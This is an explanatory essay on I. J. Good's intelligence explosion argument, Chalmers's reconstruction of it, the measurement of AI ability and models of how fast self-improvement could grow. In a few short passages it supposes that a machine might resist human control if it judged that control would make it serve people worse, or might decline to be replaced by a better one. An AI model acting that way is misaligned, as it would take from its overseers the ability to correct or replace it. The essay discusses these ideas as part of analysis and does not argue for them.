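# The intelligence explosion argument and the question of whether machines need desires to be dangerous

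## Good's argument and the terms that grew out of it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work of improving AI and quickly advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Each improvement would make the machines better at improving AI further. The idea is central to the debate about the dangers of AI because the speed of such progress would affect how long people had to notice and correct a mistake in a very capable machine. Some critics doubt that such an explosion would happen. Others doubt that a machine, however intelligent, would be dangerous without desires of its own.

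The standard statement of the idea comes from Irving John Good (1916–2009), a British mathematician and statistician. During the Second World War he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he was also one of seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer.

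### The passage of 1965

Good (1965) makes the argument in one short paragraph of the 58-page *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Much of the rest concerns neurons, because Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuits, and he wanted a theory of how groups of neurons hold meanings and memories. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reproduces the key paragraph and Good's note on the paper's origin, traces the material to talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

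The paragraph starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A program that outdid every mathematician but could not plan a military campaign would not qualify. The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine. The argument therefore starts well above human level, and how machines get that far is a separate matter, which Good addressed elsewhere in the paper by guessing at the cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can already produce human brains by having children. Good agreed that building a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would waste money, but thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the cost.

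The argument depends mostly on its next premise, that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. This is hard to deny given the word "all" in the definition, and it implies that AI can design AI. But building a better machine also takes components, electricity and experiments, and a definition based on intellectual activities doesn't guarantee any of these.

Good then infers that the machine "could design even better machines". He needs it to design something better than itself, but the premises give only that it is a better designer than any person. A natural way to fill the gap is to argue that if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a far better designer than they are, then it ought to be able to improve on their work, which is the machine itself. This is a decent argument, but it could fail if the machine is already close to the best that anyone could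 build. It could also fail if the machine surpasses every individual at design, which is all that the definition requires, but not the combined efforts of the thousands of people who produced it over decades.

Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would be left far behind, but he asserts this without argument. A machine that can design a better machine provides one improvement, while an explosion needs many improvements that stay large and come quickly. Suppose that each new machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the predecessor improved on the one before. Progress then never stops, yet the improvements never add up to more than twice the first one. Good's paragraph does not rule this out. The philosopher David Chalmers later rebuilt the argument with its premises spelled out, which makes it easier to see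 the ones Good left out.

Good also takes a small step from "could" to "would". A machine that can design its successor will do so only if someone gives it the task or something in the machine leads it to. Good does not say which he has in mind.

In the paragraph's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many readers have never seen that condition. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, an institute that works on the risks of advanced AI, quotes the paragraph but puts a full stop after "ever make", which makes Good's claim unconditional.

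Good gives no reason to expect docility, since his definition covers what the machine can do and leaves open what it will do. The condition is also oddly circular. People are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it must already be cooperative before anyone knows how to keep it so. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary film-maker James Barrat takes this as an admission that people will not work out the answer by themselves. A milder reading is that a machine that happens to be docile at first could help find a method to keep itself and its successors docile. On either reading, safety depends on the machine being docile enough to help.

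### The earlier versions

Good had expressed the idea by 1951, before the 1962 talks to which Barrat dates it. In a book review that year, excerpted in the online quotation collection *superintelligence*, Good wrote that a machine would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it could do its own programming.

Good had already described the explosion in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, people can put it to work designing a better one. He predicted that an explosion "will clearly occur", that machines will take over every problem of science and technology, and that nobody will need to work. As in 1965, he relied on an adverb, here "clearly", instead of arguing that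 the explosion would occur.

The IBM lecture is blunter than the 1965 paper about how this might end. Good says that the outcome will be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the matter. He adds, "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." This safeguard differs from the docility in the 1965 paper. Builders give a machine its aim beforehand, whereas docility means that the finished machine goes along with people. A machine could have the aim of serving people and still resist control if it judged that control would make it serve them worse.

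Good also expected little warning, because he thought mechanical brains would probably not be really useful until they were near a critical size. The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would then be very short. He therefore urged more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

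In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described a route that starts with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. Its builders would educate it, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good wrote that an "explosive" development in science would "unquestionably" follow, and a footnote defines "explosive" as far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This is a strong but finite claim about the growth of science. He did not write of an explosion of intelligence until 1965.

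In the chapter, Good also raised doubts that do not appear in the 1965 paragraph. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not, and he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise. He also noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

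Good's predicted dates were wrong. In the IBM lecture he predicted a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, and in 1962 he guessed 1978 as the date for the whole development. These errors suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't affect his argument about what would happen after someone built it.

### Good's late doubts about survival

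The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good is widely said to have reversed this view before he died, and the evidence for this is a single document. Barrat reports that when Good received the Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted an autobiographical note, written in the third person, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In the passage that Barrat prints, Good "now suspects" that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thinks international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compares people to lemmings.

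The note is probably genuine, though its text comes only through Barrat, who is careless with details. He puts Good's birth in 1915 and his wartime work in "Hut 18", where the IEEE Computer Society has 1916 and Hut 8. The society's profile of Good confirms the award and its year, but neither the profile nor the society's longer biography mentions a change of mind. In the note's favour, Good's remark in it that man will probably construct the "deus ex machina" in his own image also appears in the introduction to the 1965 paper, as Virginia Tech's record of a 2005 reissue shows. The reissue keeps the word "survival", but a reprint is weak evidence of what Good believed by then.

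By 1998, Good had come to suspect that extermination was more likely than Utopia, and the reason he gave was rivalry between nations. He had raised both possibilities as early as the IBM lecture, and he retracted nothing he had said about the explosion itself.

### "Singularity"

Turing worried about machines cleverer than people before Good did. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, they should feel greatly humbled as a species. The quoted warning does not describe a loop in which machines build better machines.

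The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology in general, which seemed to be approaching some essential singularity in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word its present meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he observed that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. He also quoted Good's paragraph, and the two ideas have been linked since. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treat "the Singularity" as a later name for Good's explosion.

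In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter meaning. The relevant kind here occurs when a quantity reaches infinity at a finite time. For example, if t is the time in years, 1/(10 − t) equals 1 after nine years, 10 after 9.9 years and 100 after 9.99 years, and it has no finite value at ten years. By contrast, a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date.

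People often confuse the two senses. In popular use, the singularity is the upheaval that machines far more intelligent than people would bring, which does not require anything to become infinite. The objection that no physical quantity grows to infinity is correct, but it refutes only the mathematical version. It does not affect Good's term "explosive", which means faster than anything before.

### The basic terms

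*Human-level AI* is an AI system that can do nearly every intellectual task as well as a capable person. The term misleadingly suggests a machine that resembles a person. The discussion notes *Superintelligence Reading Group* point out that a machine at least as good as a human at each mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them. The machine reaches human level only when its slowest-developing skill does, and by then its other skills may be far ahead.

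*Superintelligence* is the modern word for what Good called ultraintelligence, an AI system far better than any person at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) explicitly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in his definition. He left open what a superintelligence is made of, so either a single machine or a network of computers could count.

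*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing work that makes later AI better at that same work. The system may alter itself or build a successor, with or without human involvement. An AI that designs a better aeroplane does not meet this definition, because a better aeroplane does not make later AI better at designing aeroplanes. Good had part of this idea in the IBM lecture. He said that an organisation with an aim learns if it uses experience to modify its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. He then defined learning "of type II", in which the method of modifying the procedure improves, and allowed for higher types.

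An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in machine intelligence from about human level to superintelligence, driven by recursive self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it similarly, starting from human-level AI and ending with systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. Good's paragraph leaves out the growth from human level because it starts with a machine already far above people, and it compares that machine with individual people rather than with all of humanity.

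A system is *goal-directed* if it behaves so as to bring about a certain outcome and changes course when something blocks it. In 1962, Good answered the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. A homing missile turns when its target turns. He added that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all, but the example does not depend on this. A *desire* in the full human sense is more than goal-directedness, and many philosophers tie it to consciousness or to the needs of a living body. Whether a machine could have such a desire is a hard question, but a homing missile is dangerous whether or not it has one.

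Good's paragraph leaves open two largely independent questions. One is whether progress keeps accelerating as machines design better machines, or whether each round of improvement yields less than the one before until progress returns to an ordinary pace. The other is whether the danger depends on machines having wants. Good asked that the machine be docile, and Vinge denied that it would be humankind's tool at all, but in Good's own accounts of 1959 and 1962, people set the machine to work on its successor. If this process can run without the machine wanting anything, can it also cause harm that way?

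## From human-level to superhuman ability

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, extended Good's argument to cover how machines would reach human level and then pass it. He split it into separate premises so that a critic would have to choose which one to deny:

1. People will create AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

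"AI" here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" means a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" means a machine that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse, which is more than most definitions of superintelligence require.

Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for each "soon after", so all the premises could be true even if nobody experienced anything that felt like an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to far greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that IQ scores rising by three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

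Chalmers attaches the words "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People or machines may not want to build the next system, or someone may prevent them. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely.

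The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk in New York and criticized it in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, and that with unclassified defeaters the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". Chalmers answers both complaints in the paper by defining the terms and limiting defeaters to things that block the use of an ability. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, that is not a defeater, and premise 3 is false. Pigliucci's stronger objection was that intelligence is very hard to measure, because the definitions of AI+ and AI++ depend on there being amounts of it to compare.

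Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly by arguing that a brain could be simulated. If the brain is a machine, a close enough simulation should behave as intelligently as the original. He also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people ought to be able to produce it faster with foresight. In 2012 he gave the argument from evolution a smaller role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that evolution may produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, and that anyone who wonders about it must live somewhere it did. Developers have since come much closer to human-level AI through machine learning, without simulating a brain, so more of the argument now depends on what happens after AI reaches human level.

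### Whether progress would stop at human level

Chalmers defends premise 2 by asking how people would have made the human-level machine. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and simulated evolution look extendible, because people nearly always find ways to improve a program after the first version works. Having children isn't obviously extendible, since parents can't get a cleverer child by going about it more skilfully. Brain simulation on its own isn't either, because a better simulation only copies the brain more faithfully. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small extension.

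This is persuasive for technology in general, but human level could be a special case for machine learning. Today's language models learn much of what they know from text that people wrote, and a system that imitates examples may stop improving near the quality of those examples. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists training data among the things that could halt growth. He also discusses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technique behind much of the recent progress. The system attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A program can verify a correct answer that no person would have found, so this technique can take a system past human level. But Ord thinks performance may plateau where no program can check the answers. Premise 2 therefore looks well supported for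 mathematics and programming, and less so for work such as choosing what to research.

One could also dispute premise 2 by holding that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter says he knows of no good argument that people are near the limit, although he can't rule it out. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the commentators, argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can't create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room for improvement within it.

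The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises a different criticism from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who thought believers in the explosion were anthropocentric to treat human level as a critical threshold. If he is right that human level isn't special, there is no particular reason for progress to stop there either.

### Speed, copies, memory and computation

A human-level program would have advantages over a person even if nobody improved its algorithm. Its owners could run it on faster chips, give it more memory, make thousands of copies and let the copies share what they learn. It is less clear whether these changes would make it more intelligent or only more productive.

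Hutter considers the speed of a thinker separately from the speed of its surroundings. If both speed up equally, nothing changes for the thinker. If only the thinker speeds up, it makes better decisions because it can consider each one for longer, but by its own clock it also waits longer for new information. For a program running at a thousand times human speed, waiting a day for an experiment would be like a person waiting nearly three years. Extra speed would therefore help most with work such as proving theorems or writing code, and least with work that depends on slow experiments.

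Walsh argues that a dog will never beat a decent chess player, no matter how fast it thinks. Hutter likewise observes that people are more intelligent than dogs and not merely faster. So speed can't supply an ability that is missing. But a human-level program would already have the abilities that research requires. Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. The example exaggerates what thought can do, since the project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium for the bomb. Still, a large enough increase in speed could matter as much as an increase in intelligence.

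Copying also has limits. Hutter argues that if extra computing power is used only to add more individuals, the intelligence of each one stays bounded. The group may still invent things faster, and ant colonies do seem more intelligent than single ants, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part. Copies of the same program would also share its blind spots, which a team of different people might notice.

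A larger memory helps only if the program can find what it needs, and Hutter expects a limit to how much information a thinker with finite computing power can usefully search. Sharing what has been learned may be a bigger advantage than memory. A human expert takes years to train a successor, whereas developers can copy a trained network and all it has learned as a file. But copies that keep learning separately need a way to combine what they learn. Ord lists continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, as one of the skills a system could lack and still get a perfect score on a leading test.

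Giving a program more computation for each problem can improve its answers too. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 forum post, reports that when models such as GPT-5.5 have to answer without first writing out their reasoning, they succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. Models allowed to reason in writing manage software tasks that take people many hours. The two results come from different sets of tasks, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large suggests that the extra computation helps a great deal. Hutter cautions that such gains often level off in realistic learning problems.

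Chalmers agrees with Hutter that it is hard to distinguish speed from intelligence. He suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms and then stipulating which improvements count as intelligence. The label makes little difference to the problem of control, since people would struggle to supervise a machine that did a decade of research in a week even if it were no cleverer than they are.

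### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports premise 3 with a chain of machines. Suppose people build AI₁, which is 10% more intelligent than they are, and this is the best they can do. His *proportionality thesis* holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₁ should then be able to design a machine 10% more intelligent than the best people could design. Their best was AI₁ itself, so the new machine, AI₂, is 10% more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning leads to AI₃, and so on. At 10% a step, a hundredfold increase takes 49 steps. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and for enough steps to reach AI++.

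The thesis gives a reason why the improvements should stay large, which Good's argument lacked. McDermott suggested that the gains might shrink, and Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum size for each step. His reply is logically sound, but it leaves open whether machines would actually achieve gains that large.

Chalmers has little evidence that gains in intelligence would bring gains in the ability to design more intelligent machines. He observes that a relatively small advantage in ability over the average person let Turing design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing did not build a machine more intelligent than himself, so the example concerns inventiveness in general.

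A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered a parody that tests the thesis better. In it, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that this might fail because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the pupils' brains may set a limit. AI designers can change the machine that does the learning, which helps with the second problem but doesn't show that a 10% better designer produces a 10% better machine.

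Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs an ability G, such as programming, where an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have G. He also needs an ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. Pigliucci dismissed G as an unspecified quantity. Chalmers left it unspecified on purpose, because the argument works for any ability that meets the condition, but someone still has to find such an ability.

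This version also makes it easier to see how an explosion could fail even without a defeater. There may be no ability that keeps amplifying itself, either because there is an upper limit, because people can't build the first better system, or because the gains diminish. Chalmers calls these structural obstacles. Or programming ability might explode while the ability to make peace or wage war hardly changes, which he calls a correlation obstacle. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

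### The problem of measuring intelligence

Whether the thesis is true also depends on how one measures ability. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, the standard measure of strength in chess. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, if a draw counts as half a win, and a lead of 800 points to odds of 100 to 1. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress looks linear when measured in Elo points but exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord finds it unclear which description is better.

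Suppose each chess program designs a successor with twice its odds of beating a fixed opponent. On the odds scale, every generation is 100% better than the one before, as the proportionality thesis requires. But doubling the odds adds about 120 Elo points each time. A program rated 3000 therefore leads to successors rated about 3120, 3240 and 3360, and the gains shrink from 4% to 3.9% to 3.7%. The thesis fails on the Elo scale, even though the programs are the same.

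Chalmers accepted that any measure on which the argument works almost certainly has a rescaled version, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails, and he asked for a measure that fits intuitive judgements of intelligence. Intuition can sometimes settle which scale to use. Hutter imagines scoring chess programs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and then replacing the score I with 1/(1 − I). A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 goes from 10 to 100 on the new scale, and the score for perfect play becomes infinite. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible and that no real explosion has taken place. It is harder to say whether Elo points or odds better match what people mean by skill at chess.

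The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that people could devise a measure of intelligence undistorted by their own point of view. Chalmers replied that even a human-centred measure would capture something people care about. This is fair, but it doesn't settle which scale to use. The proportionality thesis would be easier to test if it concerned something countable, such as how many months or how much computation each system needs to produce the next. Some questions don't depend on the choice of scale. Ord shows, for example, that if a quantity rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

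The time horizon, a widely used measure of general AI ability, has another weakness. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in a working day.

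Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. If the machine's failure rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 1,000, the time between failures grows tenfold, and it becomes infinite once the failures stop. Likewise, a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, however long the task. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. Another system might also solve much harder computer problems with less computation. So even an infinite time horizon would not show that a system was generally superior to people.

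Equal multiples on METR's scale don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

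The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler from 29 November 2026, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

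### How AI systems have passed human level

AI has passed human level in different tasks at very different times. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but, as Hutter remarks, could do nothing else. More recent systems are far more general, but their abilities are still uneven.

The change has been fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the problem sets differ, but in 14 months the best AI systems went from failing almost all such problems to solving nearly all of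 them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information given to the model. Whether the model was close to human level at these games therefore depended on which software counted as part of it.

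AI models' time horizons have grown to the limit of what METR's test can reliably measure. In a table from January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Ord notes that the longest tasks in the test take people 16 hours, and METR warns against using the test to estimate longer horizons.

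METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly what one would expect if training takes systems past human level mainly on tasks where a program can check the answers.

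In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, because test designers have to choose tasks with a clear right answer. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI and Google, since Anthropic had not released comparable data. It also covers only a few months, a short period from which to infer a lasting slowdown.

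There may therefore be no single moment when AI reaches "human level", since it may be superhuman at mathematics years before its slowest skill catches up. Chalmers noted that his chain of machines could start with a system well below human level, if that system could build a better one. So ability at AI research matters more for an intelligence explosion than average ability across all tasks. METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 found that human researchers still controlled the work and used AI largely as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Coding is a large part of AI research, but so is judging which ideas are worth pursuing, and those judgments usually can't be checked quickly.

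## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

Chalmers assumes that the gains in his chain of machines stay large, but real gains can shrink even when there is a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools that engineers use to design better chips. That loop has existed for decades without runaway growth. Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, and a few lines of algebra give the threshold.

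### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. An AI uses its thinking to make AI think better, and the outcome depends on how much extra thinking this yields, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The reaction grows exponentially if every 10,000 neutrons lead on average to more than 10,000 in the next round, and dies out if they lead to fewer. In Fermi's reactor they led to about 10,006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. If the neutrons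 released immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the return on each round determines whether the reaction grows, but the speed also depends on how long a round takes.

On the most sceptical view Yudkowsky considers, self-improvement soon fades. Many search problems need exponentially more computation for each further gain, so an AI that puts w units of thought into improving itself might get back only log(w). With 1,000 units and logarithms to base 10, it gets back 3. If it reinvests those, it has 1,003 units to use, and log(1,003) is about 3.001, so another round changes almost nothing. A more moderate view, which Yudkowsky attributes roughly to Hanson, is that AI will join a world economy that already reinvests its gains and gradually raise its growth rate.

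Yudkowsky argues that returns could be much higher. Evolution did not need exponentially more time for each substantial improvement in the brains of human ancestors. People have also never been able to use the benefits of farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

Every side of this debate can cite historical examples. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating only linearly, but a linear rise in Elo means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intel spent exponentially more on research to keep improving its chips, yet computing power doubled faster than the spending did. Yudkowsky concludes that people should model what causes progress instead of extrapolating from whichever past curve they favour.

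Bostrom proposed a simple form for such a model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power rises with intelligence. If doubling the intelligence doubles the effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, because each doubling also doubles the rate of improvement. Falling recalcitrance makes growth faster than exponential, and rising recalcitrance makes it slower. This framework helps organise the disagreement, but it can't be used to make predictions until someone can measure recalcitrance separately from the progress it is supposed to explain.

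### Three kinds of growth

Algorithmic efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same result takes half the computation, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is how fast A is rising at time t. On the right, k is a positive constant, and the exponent p measures how strongly current efficiency helps further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is the percentage by which A rises each year.

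If p is 1, the growth rate doesn't depend on A, so it stays constant and A grows exponentially. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. With p = ½, for example, the growth rate halves every time A quadruples. A keeps rising, but each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with A and the doublings get shorter. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before it.

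When p is above 1, A also reaches infinity at a finite date. This is easiest to see for p = 2. Let B = 1/A, so that B shrinks towards zero as A grows. A small rise of ΔA in A lowers B by about ΔA/A². In a short time Δt, A rises by kA²Δt, so B falls by kA²Δt/A² = kΔt. B therefore falls at the constant rate k. It starts at 1/A₀, where A₀ is the starting value of A, and reaches zero after a time of 1/(kA₀), when A becomes infinite. If time is in years, k = 1 and A₀ = 1/10, this takes ten years, and A follows the curve 1/(10 − t), the earlier example of a mathematical singularity.

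Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something would stop the growth first, much as bacteria that double every hour eventually run out of food. The equation could still be the best available description of a long stretch of progress before the growth stops.

### When AI does the research

Most recent estimates of p start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

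dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

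With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. Technology has nonetheless grown steadily, which Jones attributes to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

AI changes this because better algorithms can supply more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

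dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The constants δ and C^λ together correspond to k, and the exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is greater than 1 exactly when λ > β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose human researchers have kept efficiency, A, growing at a steady rate. In Jones's equation that rate is δL^λ/A^β, where L is research effort, so L^λ and A^β must have grown by the same factor. Each time L doubles, L^λ grows by a factor of 2^λ. A^β must grow by that factor too, so A grows by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is r doublings. People can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI takes over the work.

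Two examples show how much depends on β. Both have λ = 0.6, and in both the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent, p | 1.1 | 0.85 |
| Change in length from one doubling to the next | 7% shorter | 11% longer |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 45 months | 100 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |

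Efficiency would reach infinity after about 90 months if β = 0.5, but never if β = 0.75. Yet after the first two years, it would have risen about 23-fold in the accelerating case and 11-fold in the fading one. Both would look like extremely fast progress, and it might be hard to tell from noisy data which was under way.

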